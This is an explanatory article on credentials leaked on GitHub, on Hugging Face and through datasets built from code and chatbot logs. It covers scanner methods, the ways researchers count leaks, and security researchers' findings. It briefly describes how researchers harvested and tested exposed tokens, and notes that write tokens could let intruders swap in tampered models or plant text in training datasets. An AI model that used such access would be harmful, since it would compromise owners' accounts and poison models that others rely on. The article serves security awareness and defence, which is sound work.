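# Leaked credentials in public model hubs and AI-generated code

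## What a credential is and how it becomes public

A credential, which programmers also call a secret, is a string of characters that proves to a computer system that its holder is authorized. A person can log in by typing a password, but a program has to run without someone typing, so a developer stores a credential that the program sends whenever it charges a card, reads a database or queries a language model. Anyone else who can read the credential can usually use it too. Large numbers of working credentials are publicly visible on GitHub, which hosts code, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Some give access to AI services that their owners pay for, or to models that their owners meant to keep private.

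### Keys, tokens and logins

Online services accept requests from other programs through an application programming interface, or API. An API key is a credential that lets a program make these requests, and the service bills them to the key's owner. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe both issue API keys.

An access token is a credential that a service issues to a user or organisation with stated permissions. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Hugging Face's documentation page *User access tokens* describes three roles. A token with the read role can read every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A token with the write role can also change any repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token gives access only to what its owner selects, down to a single model. Since July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026),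 users can start from ready-made scopes such as Read-Only, Inference (running models) or Full Access.

Cloud keys control rented computers and storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues each key in two parts, an Access Key ID that begins with AKIA and a Secret Access Key that has no recognisable form. A database login consists of a username, a password and the database's address, which developers often write together on one line.

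Most of these credentials work for anyone who holds them, because the service checks the string and cannot tell who sent it. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common type of access token, defines a "bearer token" as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving anything further.

A leaked credential does not always give access on its own. Some services let owners restrict where a key works, and one part of a two-part credential is of little use alone. In practice, though, the parts tend to leak together. In *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves searched new GitHub files for credentials that need a second part. For every such type, at least 80% of the files also contained a second part within five lines. Owners can also encrypt private keys, the long cryptographic keys that open servers, but none of the RSA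 private keys in the study were encrypted.

### One key, from a laptop to the public record

GitHub stores code in repositories, which are project folders. By October 2025, the site hosted 630 million projects for more than 180 million users, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). A program called Git records each set of changes to a repository as a commit, which stays in the repository's history after later edits.

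Suppose a developer named Ana subscribes to a translation service and receives the API key `demo_live_k7Qz9xTb`. She wants to try a short script, so she pastes the key into it. The key is now a hard-coded credential, meaning one written directly into source code or a configuration file. Ana then commits the script, but the commit exists only on her laptop, so it has done no harm yet.

Then she pushes, which uploads her commits to GitHub. Her repository is public, so people who were not meant to have the key can read it, which makes it an exposed credential. They can also find it quickly. When Meli and colleagues pushed a known string to GitHub once a minute for a day, it took a median of 20 seconds to appear in the site's search results.

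The next morning Ana notices her mistake. She deletes the line, changes the script so that it reads the key from a setting on her own machine, commits and pushes again. The current script no longer contains the key, but anyone who opens the earlier commit can still read it, because Git stored the deletion as a new change on top of the old version. Meli and colleagues tracked the credentials they had found, including those whose owners had removed the credential but kept the repository. None of these owners had rewritten the history, and every removed credential was still readable there.

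Rewriting history is possible, with a tool that rebuilds the old commits without the key, but it is laborious and leaky. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists the places where the old commits may survive:

- copies of the repository on other people's machines (clones) or in other people's accounts (forks)
- cached pages on GitHub, which anyone who knows a commit's identifier can open
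- pull requests, the proposals to merge changes, that refer to the old commits

A colleague who updates an old clone and pushes it will put the key back. Someone with an old clone can also compare it with the rewritten version to see exactly what Ana wanted to hide.

Ana can make every copy of the key stop working by revoking it, which means cancelling it at the service that issued it. If the script still has to run, she needs to rotate the key, which means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. GitHub recommends revoking or rotating as the first step and adds that this may be enough, without rewriting the repository's history. The old key stays public, but the translation service now refuses it. Revoking the key does not undo any earlier misuse, so Ana should still check her account for use that was not hers. She also has to revoke the key at the translation service herself.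 GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in public repositories, according to GitHub's *About evaluating alerts*, but Ana's key was issued by the translation service.

The same accident can happen on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts AI models, datasets and demonstration apps). Hugging Face has millions of models, at least a million datasets and more than a million apps, which it calls Spaces. Users can upload to the site with Git, so earlier versions remain there too. A Space is a running program that may need a credential for an outside service. A dataset may consist of text that its maker collected elsewhere, including code and any credentials in that code.

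### How a scanner searches

A scanner is a program that searches files for strings that look like credentials. To catch a key like Ana's after she has deleted it, the scanner has to read old commits too. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes how the company's own scanner checks each incoming push and the entire history on all branches.

Most scanners start by searching for known patterns. An AWS Access Key ID, for example, is AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits, and few other strings fit that pattern. How well this works depends on the format the issuer chose. GitHub's older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, the same form as a commit identifier. In 2021 GitHub described a new format with a prefix such as `ghp_` and a six-character checksum at the end, which a scanner can check against the rest of the token. The company expected the prefix alone to reduce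 the false alarm rate to 0.5%.

Search patterns for GitHub's old token format still produce many false matches. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services and found roughly 2 million matches. About 1.9 million of these matched the GitHub pattern, but most were tracking IDs, file fingerprints and similar strings, and 119 were working tokens.

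Matching even a narrow pattern shows only that a string has the right format. The placeholder `AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX` fits the AWS pattern. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) found that one scanner had reported part of a web address, `add-a-file-using-the-`, as a token for the code-hosting site GitLab because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" appeared nearby. Pattern matching also misses every credential without a rule, and ordinary passwords follow no pattern.

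To catch credentials without a known form, or to weed out placeholders, many scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the fraction of the string's characters that are x, and the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. The result is in bits per character. In `password`, six letters occur once and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 each, and s occurs twice and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, so the total is 2.75 bits. The random part of Ana's key, `k7Qz9xTb`, has eight different characters and scores 8 × 0.375 = 3 bits. A run of eight identical letters scores zero.

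The gap between 2.75 and 3 is small, and longer strings do not necessarily widen it. In an example from Basak and colleagues, `ThisIsAReallyLongString` and a jumble of 47 letters and digits both score about 4.1 bits, so no cut-off can usefully separate them. An old-style GitHub token scores even lower, at most 4 bits, because it draws on only sixteen different characters. A cut-off strict enough to reject the English phrase would therefore reject every such token as well. It would also reject weak passwords. *AssetHarvester* (2024), a study of credentials and the systems they protect, reports low-entropy credentials that guarded real databases and servers.

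Meli and colleagues used entropy more cautiously, comparing each string only with others of the same type and discarding it if its entropy lay more than three standard deviations from the average. They also discarded strings that contained a common English word of five letters or more, or a run such as AAAA or ABCD. These filters suit credentials with a distinctive format but would be useless for passwords, which the study left out.

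A scanner's precision is the share of its reports that are real credentials, and its recall is the share of real credentials that it reports. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 repositories with manually labelled credentials. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct credentials. The open-source tool Gitleaks found 88%, but more than half of its reports were wrong. Those results are for 2023 versions, but the trade-off remains. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a test on the code of live web applications, one pattern-based scanner produced 1,402 false alarms, largely because it did not use context. Another scanner that did use context reached 78.4% precision but found only 20.6% of the credentials.

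Some scanners now use language models to read that context. In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* described a check on whether the code uses a suspicious value to log in somewhere. The check removed 75.76% of alerts that customers had already confirmed as false. The test included only false alarms, so it didn't measure how many real credentials the check might discard.

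### Testing whether a credential works

A scanner can correctly recognise a credential that stopped working years ago. To check whether the credential still works, the scanner can send it in a harmless request to the service that issued it. For an AWS key, the open-source scanner TruffleHog requests only the identity of the account. GitHub's *About validity checks* describes the same approach, with read-only requests to the least intrusive endpoint available. A credential is live if the issuing service still accepts it when somebody tests it.

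The service's reply can be hard to interpret. Normally the code 200 means that the service accepted the credential and 401 means that it did not. Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* describes exceptions. The payment service Braintree returns 200 almost regardless of whether the credential is valid, and gives the result in the text of the reply. Another service returns 429, "too many requests", when a valid key has used up its allowance, so a scanner that accepts only a 200 would miss a working key. A network failure doesn't show whether the credential works. Database logins are even harder to check, since the scanner must first assemble a working connection, and an error may come from the connection's settings rather than the credential. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a service should return 403 to a valid token that lacks permission for the particular request, and a careless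 scanner could mistake that token for an invalid one.

For these reasons GitHub sorts credentials into active, inactive and unknown. "Unknown" also covers every type its scanner cannot test. Meli and colleagues chose not to test any keys, partly because even a harmless request could cost the key's owner money or use up an allowance.

### Three ways to count

One scan can therefore yield three valid totals. Strings detected are all the matches the scanner reports, including repeats and false alarms. Unique credentials are the distinct strings left after researchers discard the false alarms, each counted once no matter how many files contain it. Live credentials are the unique credentials that the issuing service accepted.

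A hypothetical scan of public repositories reports 10,000 strings. Of these, 7,000 are commit identifiers, file fingerprints and placeholders. The other 3,000 are real credentials, but only 500 are distinct. The scanner can test 400 of those, and the services accept 40.

| Count | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Strings detected | 10,000 | "10,000 secrets found in public code" |
| Unique credentials | 500 | "500 credentials exposed" |
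| Live credentials | 40 | "40 working keys left in the open" |

The percentages also depend on what is counted. The 40 live credentials are 0.4% of the strings, 8% of the unique credentials and 10% of the unique credentials that the scanner could test. The 100 it couldn't test may or may not work. If 300 people had copied Ana's script with the key still in it, their copies would add 300 to the top row but nothing to the second, which already counts her key once. After she revoked the key, it would add nothing to the third row.

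Counts from real scans vary widely depending on whether they cover all matched strings, unique credentials or only live ones. Meli and colleagues counted 575,456 strings and 201,642 unique credentials, but did not report how many were live. In the 818 repositories that Basak and colleagues used, 97,479 strings matched the patterns. Human reviewers judged 15,084 of them to be real, and 4,457 of those were unique. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million strings and found 1,748 live credentials, which appeared on 9,804 websites. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it got more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 of them came from five repositories, and none of the credentials in that group were active. They were test data, cancelled keys and fakes that GitHub's engineers had written to test the scanner.

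## Detected, live and harmful: exposed credentials on GitHub

More than half a million credentials in public GitHub code still worked in July 2026, according to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The best-known yearly count of detected credentials is about fifty times larger. There is no comparable count of credentials that could do serious damage, because the damage depends on what each one gives access to.

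### The first large count

Meli and colleagues searched GitHub in 2017 and 2018 for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key, which they chose because each has a distinctive format. The API keys were for 11 platforms, which included Google, Amazon, Stripe and Twitter but no AI companies.

For almost six months, the researchers queried GitHub's search engine every half hour, which caught about 99% of the new files that matched their queries. They also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories with open-source licences, about 13% of all public repositories. Only 3.5% of the credentials appeared in both collections.

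The half-hourly search found 134,887 distinct strings in 172 days, or about 780 a day. This suggests a lower rate than the paper's statement that thousands of new credentials leaked daily. The median was 1,793 distinct strings a day, which may be higher than the average because a string that appeared on several days was counted on each of them, or because the search did not run every day.

In April 2018 the researchers began checking whether newly found credentials were still in the current version of the repository. About 6% disappeared within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days, leaving 81% in place. The researchers didn't test any keys, so they could not tell how many of the removed or remaining credentials still worked.

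Reviewers read the code around 240 strings, half of them AWS keys and half RSA private keys, to judge whether each owner would have wanted to keep the string secret. From this sample, the researchers estimated that 89% of all the credentials were sensitive. This estimate assumes that AWS keys are typical of all API keys, which is doubtful. Two thirds of the distinct credentials were Google API keys or Google OAuth IDs. An OAuth ID is often not considered secret on its own, and Truffle Security points out that some Google API keys, such as those for maps, are meant to appear in web pages.

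### 28.65 million new credentials in 2025

Headlines usually quote a figure from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the yearly report of GitGuardian, which sells credential detection tools. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hard-coded credentials in 1.94 billion public GitHub commits made during 2025. New credentials rose 34% from the year before, while commits rose 43%.

GitGuardian uses specific detectors, which look for the format of one service's keys, and generic detectors, which look for passwords, private keys and other strings without a standard format. The company counts every match if the format is reliable, but if a detector is prone to false alarms, it counts a credential only when it judges the first occurrence valid. The total of 28.65 million is therefore mainly a count of detected credentials, and the company does not say how many were live.

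GitGuardian has published the share of detected credentials that still work for places other than GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* reports that 101,186 of 1,179,475 distinct credentials on Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, passed an automatic test of whether they still worked, or about 9%. The share on GitHub could well differ, because GitHub notifies some issuers of leaks and they cancel the keys quickly.

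GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and its report ends with links to a free trial and a demo. It also decides which strings count. GitGuardian says its filter for false alarms is at least 99% precise, based on an internal evaluation.

GitHub, which also sells detection tools, has published quite different totals from GitGuardian's. *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) reports that GitHub detected over 1 million leaked credentials on public repositories in the first eight weeks of 2024, a pace that would give about 6.5 million for the year. GitHub later put the 2024 total at more than 39 million "across GitHub", which may include private repositories. GitGuardian's original figure for that year was 23.77 million.

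### Growth of 34% or 21%

GitGuardian's figure of 34% growth in 2025 is based on a revised 2024 count. Growth was only 21% against the original count of 23.77 million. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021. The revised series on its website shows 21 million for 2024, and growth of 34% implies about 21.4 million, so the revision removed around 2.4 million credentials from the 2024 count.

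Both reports also give the split between specific and generic credentials, so we can work out where the changes happened. The figures below are in millions and rounded.

| | 2024, first published | 2024, revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 10.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Generic | 13.8 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Total | 23.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 |

Almost all the credentials removed by the revision were generic, as expected from a filter aimed at generic false alarms. The 34% figure is the fairer comparison in that both years went through the same filter.

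Most of the growth, however, is in specific credentials, which rose by about 60%, against 11% for generic ones. GitGuardian added 105 specific detectors in 2025 and acknowledges that some credentials it would once have labelled generic now count as specific. It seems to have run the new detectors only on commits from 2025, because running them on 2024 commits should have raised that year's specific count, which stayed at about 10 million. Relabelling a credential doesn't change the total, but credentials that the older detectors had missed altogether would add to the apparent growth.

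Even at 34%, the number of credentials grew more slowly than the number of commits, which rose by 42.7%. If both published rates hold, credentials per thousand commits fell by about 6%, from 15.7 to 14.8 (1.34 / 1.427 = 0.94). The earlier report gave a slightly higher number of commits for 2024, which would reduce the fall to about 3%. The number of active developers rose by 33%, so credentials per developer hardly changed in 2025, although they had risen since 2021.

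GitGuardian describes the number of credentials per repository as stable. It partly credits push protection, a GitHub feature that blocks a push containing a recognised credential unless the developer overrides it. But the share of monitored public repositories containing at least one credential rose to 5.6% in 2025, from 4.6% in the previous report. The two percentages come from different versions of GitGuardian's detection system, so some of that increase may not be real.

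### Keys for AI services

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They increased faster than the amount of code, with the number per commit rising by about 27%. But they made up only 4.5% of all the credentials counted in 2025 and about 8% of the overall increase from 2024.

Better detection explains some of the 81% increase, though the published figures do not show how much. Many of the detectors added in 2025 were for AI services. But leaks also rose steeply for some services that the company had already counted in 2024. Leaked keys for Groq, which runs models for other companies, rose by 211%, and those for Weights & Biases, which tracks training experiments, by 114%. Leaks of Hugging Face tokens were stable.

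The AI figures are also hard to reconcile. AI services accounted for 3.4% of specific credentials, or about 540,000, which is less than half of the 1,275,105 attributed to AI. The rest may be generic credentials that a classifier assigned to AI, a category that was new in this report. The same calculation gives about 270,000 specific AI credentials for 2024, so even this narrower group doubled.

The total for 2025 includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. If the 2024 count included almost none, these keys account for about a fifth of the increase. GitGuardian cites them as an example of how protection lags behind new providers. GitHub did not add a check for whether a DeepSeek key is live until March 2026 (*Secret scanning pattern updates*, 2026). The lag can end for older providers. GitGuardian saw a sharp drop in leaked OpenAI keys after GitHub turned on push protection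 by default in early 2024.

### Public and internal repositories

In 2025, 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one hard-coded credential, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers being less careful with code that outsiders cannot read.

The two groups also contain different kinds of software. The company's data on internal repositories comes from its customers, businesses that need credentials to run their systems, while many public repositories may never handle a credential. GitGuardian gave this reason in 2025 for not directly comparing repositories that use a password vault with public repositories in general, and it applies here too. The sixfold difference is therefore a poor measure of carelessness.

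Credentials in internal repositories are not yet exposed, but a break-in can expose thousands of these repositories at once. In October 2025, intruders copied data from 28,000 internal repositories belonging to the consulting business of Red Hat, a software company, affecting about 800 organisations.

### Credentials that still worked

Truffle Security, which develops the TruffleHog scanner and sells detection tools, searched for credentials in The Stack v3, a copy of public GitHub code made for training language models. The collection holds 224 million repositories and 58 billion files as of August 2025. On 27 and 28 July 2026, the company tested the possible credentials it had found. It found that 543,699 distinct credentials worked, and half of them had been public for more than two years.

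This is probably an undercount. The Stack v3 contains only the current version of each repository's default branch, so the count misses credentials that survive only in older commits. It also misses credentials that TruffleHog cannot recognise or test.

The live credentials appeared in 1,103,438 places. Even if each place were in a different repository, fewer than 0.5% of the repositories would contain a live credential. That is less than a tenth of the share in which GitGuardian detected credentials (5.6%). The gap is large, although the percentages cover different sets of repositories and owners had almost a year to revoke keys between the end of the collection and the test.

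The biggest groups were Google Cloud service account credentials (69,041), MongoDB logins (51,067) and Google API keys (33,343). Truffle Security calculated that 51.8% of the live credentials were of types that push protection does not block by default.

It also found 11.62 live credentials per million files last changed in 2025, compared with 9.54 for 2022 and 3.72 for 2014, and concluded that leaks have never been so dense. But owners had had twelve years to revoke keys from 2014 and about one year to revoke keys from 2025. The figures would be higher for more recent files even if developers had always leaked credentials at the same rate, so they do not contradict the fall in detected credentials per commit.

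In a smaller count published the same month, GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps that GitHub still accepted. GitHub Apps are programs that act on repositories. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* that some of the keys gave administrator access.

### The same problem on websites

Demir and other university researchers scanned a September 2025 archive of websites' landing pages, each recorded after a browser had loaded all its scripts. TruffleHog recognised 557 types of credential in the archive, and the researchers tested those for 14 services.

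| Source | Where they looked | Credentials | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues | GitHub files, 2017–2018 | 201,642 distinct | No |
| GitGuardian | GitHub commits, 2025 | 28.65 million detected | Only for some types |
| Truffle Security | Current code in 224 million GitHub repositories | 543,699 live | July 2026 |
| Demir and colleagues | Landing pages of about 10 million websites | 1,748 live | Yes, for 14 services |

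The website total is small partly because the researchers tested few services and read only one page per site, so it does not show that websites are safer than repositories.

In their results, the share of detected keys that were live varied widely by service: 85% for Telegram, 42% for the payment service Stripe, 19% for AWS and 18% for OpenAI. Only 181 of the 1,037 detected OpenAI keys were live, so counting them all would overstate the number of live keys almost sixfold. Most of the failed OpenAI and AWS keys had the correct format but had already been revoked or replaced.

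Scanning GitHub would have missed many of the credentials on these websites. In 84% of cases the credential was in a JavaScript file, and 62% of those files were bundles, which a build tool makes by combining many scripts into one. The tool can copy a key from a developer's private settings into the bundle even if the key was never in the repository. Several site owners told the researchers this had happened to them.

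Demir and colleagues then emailed the affected sites. Within two weeks the number of credentials visible on the pages fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had taken the credential off the page without cancelling it.

### What a working key opens

A live credential can be harmless. If a student publishes the login for a practice database of invented customers, a scanner will correctly report that the login works, but an intruder gains little from it. MongoDB logins made up 18.8% of the credentials GitGuardian found in public repositories in 2024 and only 3.9% in private ones, so quite a few of the public ones may belong to hobby projects. GitGuardian's risk model rates about 10% of live credentials as low-impact, for example because they open only a test environment.

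The opposite case is a password that protects a company's real customer records on a server reachable only from the company's own network. An outside scanner cannot test that password, but an intruder who gets into the network can use it. Among 1.3 million credentials that it could not test, GitGuardian rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high-risk. It calculated that a company that dealt only with credentials confirmed as live would miss 46% of the critical ones. Generic credentials were involved in 35% of critical incidents and in 51% of those rated high or critical.

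These figures describe businesses that use GitGuardian's platform, not public GitHub. "Critical" means a score of at least 85 out of 100 in GitGuardian's risk model, which uses context such as where the credential was found. It doesn't mean that anyone observed damage. Over 92% of the untestable credentials scored below high-risk, so a failed or missing test doesn't by itself indicate danger.

No service can be used to test whether a private key works, but researchers can match some leaked keys to public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. GitGuardian and Google compared 1 million leaked private keys with these logs and matched 4.5% of them to trusted certificates. Only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025, but about half of the matched keys had belonged to a valid certificate when they leaked. Someone holding such a key could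 have impersonated the website. The owners included several Fortune 500 companies.

A token's permissions are more direct evidence of possible harm. When GitGuardian checked leaked GitHub tokens for its 2025 report, 96% could write to repositories as well as read them. Demir and colleagues found that their 119 live GitHub tokens could reach 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. The tokens gave administrator rights over 7,942 of the 9,720. Access varied widely, from no repositories for some tokens to 3,496 for one.

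Owners do not always know how much access their leaked keys give. Nine of the 40 who explained their leaks to the researchers said the key was safe to publish. One had good reason, because its AWS key could only add data to a single stream, so an intruder could at most submit junk or run up costs. Several others were wrong about what their keys allowed. A developer of radio-transmitter firmware used by many drone and toy makers said his exposed GitHub token could only read public repositories. When he checked, he found that it had full access, which would let an intruder alter the firmware.

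## Original leaks and copies: exposed credentials on Hugging Face

Most of the working credentials that researchers have found on Hugging Face leaked somewhere else first, often in code on GitHub. Someone then collected the code into a dataset and uploaded it with the credentials still inside. The rest are original leaks, where the publisher of a repository uploaded their own credential by mistake.

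Who can fix a leak depends on whether it is an original or a copy. Suppose a research group copies millions of GitHub repositories into a dataset, including one that contains Ana's translation key, which she hasn't yet revoked. The group can delete the key from its dataset but can't revoke it. Ana can, but she has probably never heard of the dataset, so warning the group does little good unless someone there tells her. If the group had uploaded its own Hugging Face token, it could revoke the token itself once warned.

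### Lasso Security's search in 2023

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports an early count that covered only Hugging Face's own access tokens. The security company Lasso searched for them on Hugging Face and GitHub in November 2023.

GitHub's code search had about 2,400 matches for the token pattern but displayed only the first 100. Lasso got around the limit by running a separate search for each pair of letters that could follow the token's prefix, so that each search returned few enough results to read. Hugging Face's search did not accept patterns, so the researchers searched for short fragments of tokens instead.

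They then sent each token to `whoami`, a Hugging Face function that returns the owner's name, email address and organisations, along with the token's permissions. Hugging Face accepted 1,681 of the tokens. This total is not limited to leaks on Hugging Face, and Lanyado does not say how many tokens came from each site. The search could not detect other kinds of credentials, such as cloud keys.

The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Lanyado writes that "655 users' tokens" had write permissions, 77 of them to organisations. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* wrongly reported this as 655 organisations' tokens. Lanyado's phrase could mean 655 tokens or the tokens of 655 users, though the first reading fits the rest of the sentence better. On that reading, 39% of the working tokens allowed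 changes to at least one repository, and fewer than 5% allowed changes to an organisation's repository.

Lanyado reports that those few tokens gave full read and write access to the accounts of the organisations behind three well-known families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. An intruder could have replaced a model that people had downloaded millions of times with a tampered version. Lasso demonstrated the access by creating a new model repository called "test" in Meta's account, and does not report changing any existing model. The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, so an intruder could have planted text for later models to learn from.

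Lasso had read access to more than ten thousand private models. Lanyado says that Lasso was able to "steal" them (his quotation marks), but describes downloading only one, a private Microsoft model. For this download, Lasso used an older type of token that belonged to an organisation rather than a person. Hugging Face had declared these tokens obsolete, and its software library refused them at login. Its servers still accepted them for reading, so Lasso only had to change the library slightly to get in. Hugging Face closed this gap after Lasso reported it.

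Lasso could warn the owners directly because `whoami` had supplied their email addresses. Many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day.

### Unauthorised access to stored credentials in 2024

Developers can save a Space's credentials in its settings instead of writing them into the code. Hugging Face calls these stored credentials "secrets" and passes them to the app when it runs.

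In 2024 Hugging Face told customers that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had accessed "a subset of Spaces' secrets". It revoked the tokens among those secrets and notified affected users, according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. It also urged users to replace their other keys, since it could not cancel credentials that other services had issued.

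The scale of the incident is unknown. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* noted that the number of users or apps affected was unconfirmed, and TechTarget's headline was *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. According to Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, the disclosure establishes that Hugging Face detected access involving its store of credentials and treated them as potentially exposed, but not that the intruder copied all of them or used any.

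The owners had not published anything, so the incident does not add to the counts of credentials in public files. It is separate from the July 2026 intrusion, which involved stolen API keys.

### 221,303 live credentials in datasets

The largest search of Hugging Face so far is Truffle Security's scan of its public datasets. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports that the company copied every repository it could find in the dataset section, with all branches and large files. Much of the content was in compressed or table formats that a scanner cannot read directly, so the researchers converted it to plain text before running TruffleHog with its live tests switched on.

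The scan covered 186.9 million distinct files and 7.6 petabytes (7,600 terabytes), and found 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Those datasets were 0.7% of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, or 0.9% of the roughly 670,000 for which the scan finished cleanly. The 0.7% figure is accurate only if the scan missed no live credentials in the other 145,000, and the 0.9% figure only if all 6,003 affected datasets were among those that finished.

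The scan found no live credentials in more than 99% of datasets. The affected datasets contained an average of at least 37 each, and the average is higher if each credential is counted again in every dataset that contains it. A few huge collections of code and web text account for most of the total.

Ayrey describes some groups of credentials in detail:

| Type | Live | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
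| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 could write to repositories, 70 could administer an organisation |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 349 | 223 could write to repositories, 112 could administer an organisation |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Upload packaged software |
| Google Cloud service account keys | 8,557 | Act in 3,811 cloud projects, with varying permissions |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list the account's storage folders |
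| Database logins | 8,594 | Connect to databases, most of them small |
| Slack and Mailgun credentials | 5,885 | Use workplace chat or send email |

These groups and 11,496 keys for AI providers add up to about 39,000 credentials, less than a fifth of the total. Ayrey chose them to show that leaked keys matter, so they may not be typical of the rest.

Even some of the groups in the table contain many credentials of little value. Database names such as "test" and "myfirstdatabase" were common, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But 89 MongoDB and 5 Postgres databases held more than a gigabyte each, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. The researchers read only the sizes, not the contents, and a large database may be worthless to an intruder.

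The leaked AWS keys gave access to at least 185 terabytes of data in Amazon's cloud storage. Some of that could have been public anyway, so the researchers checked the settings of the largest accounts. They found 51.7 terabytes in folders that blocked public access, which the owners evidently meant to keep private.

One credential led to 393 gigabytes of personal data. Ayrey estimates that the data covers 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. This averages about 1.3 kilobytes per person, enough for a short record. Ayrey does not explain the estimate but promises details in a later post.

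### Tokens that could change models and software

Truffle Security traced most of the 787 live Hugging Face tokens to a source. About 700 had been copied in with material from elsewhere, and 63, or about 8% of those traced, were original leaks that publishers had uploaded to their own accounts. Original leaks may once have been more common, because Hugging Face automatically revokes some of its own tokens when they appear in public repositories, and a scan for live credentials would miss those.

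An original leak typically happened when a publisher left the token used to upload a dataset in one of the uploaded files. Ayrey mentions notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), temporary files and backups as examples of such files. Anyone who finds a token with write access can change the account where they found it. In one case, the head of product at an AI infrastructure start-up left a token with write access in the company's test dataset. In another, an administrator of several organisations that publish training data exposed a write token in one of their datasets.

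A copied token gives the same access as the original, but its presence in a dataset doesn't show whose account it opens. The token belongs to someone other than the dataset's publisher, so the reader has to ask Hugging Face whose it is, as Lasso did.

Every live AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Docker or database credential that the researchers could attribute belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher, but Ayrey does not say how many they could attribute. The pattern is plausible because publishers need a Hugging Face token, not a cloud key, to upload a dataset, so they have less reason to have a cloud key in the same folder.

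An intruder could use the 349 GitHub tokens to do harm well beyond Hugging Face. Besides the permissions in the table, 130 tokens allowed changes to the automated workflows that build and test software, and 110 allowed the publishing of software packages. These figures overlap because many tokens had several permissions. An intruder could use such a token to add malicious code to a program, and users would receive it with the next update.

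One of the GitHub tokens belonged to the founder of a widely used registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The founder's account was also linked to the official MCP organisation, whose code several major AI coding tools use. Ayrey does not state whether this token could change the organisation's repositories. At least one GitHub token was an original leak. A developer had uploaded it inside a speech dataset, and it could administer an organisation and delete repositories.

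### How one key reached 1,131 datasets

The most widely copied credential in the scan was a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, and it first appeared in a chat window.

1. Someone pasted the key into a conversation with ChatGPT.
2. WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, included that conversation.
3. Other people made new datasets from WildChat. They selected some conversations, removed duplicates or mixed the text with other material, then published the results on Hugging Face.
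4. Still others built on those datasets. By the time of the scan, the key was in 1,131 datasets and 10,162 places within their files.

None of these steps required anyone to notice the key. Removing duplicates does not remove the key, because it leaves one copy of each conversation in place.

This one key was in almost a fifth of the 6,003 affected datasets. If its owner revoked it, there would be one fewer live credential, but there could be as many as 1,131 fewer affected datasets, depending on how many contained other live credentials. The number of affected datasets is therefore a poor measure of how many separate mistakes people made.

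Deleting the key would be far harder than revoking it. The publishers of all 1,131 datasets would have to remove it, and copies that people had already downloaded would remain. Revoking the key makes every copy useless, as Ayrey acknowledges, though earlier in the same post Ayrey writes that revoking it "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies".

The scan also found a live AWS key belonging to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. About 18 copies existed. Ayrey calls chatbots a new leak path but doesn't say how many credentials came through chat logs, so the two cases don't show how common such leaks are.

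Code and web pages are the larger known sources. The Stack, a collection of public GitHub code, and its derivatives contained 51,571 of the live credentials, or 23%. The Dolma datasets, which the research institute AllenAI built for training language models, contained 28,110. Some keys appear in both groups. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is another source. Truffle Security had earlier found 11,908 live keys in 400 terabytes of it, according to Ayrey's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* (2026).

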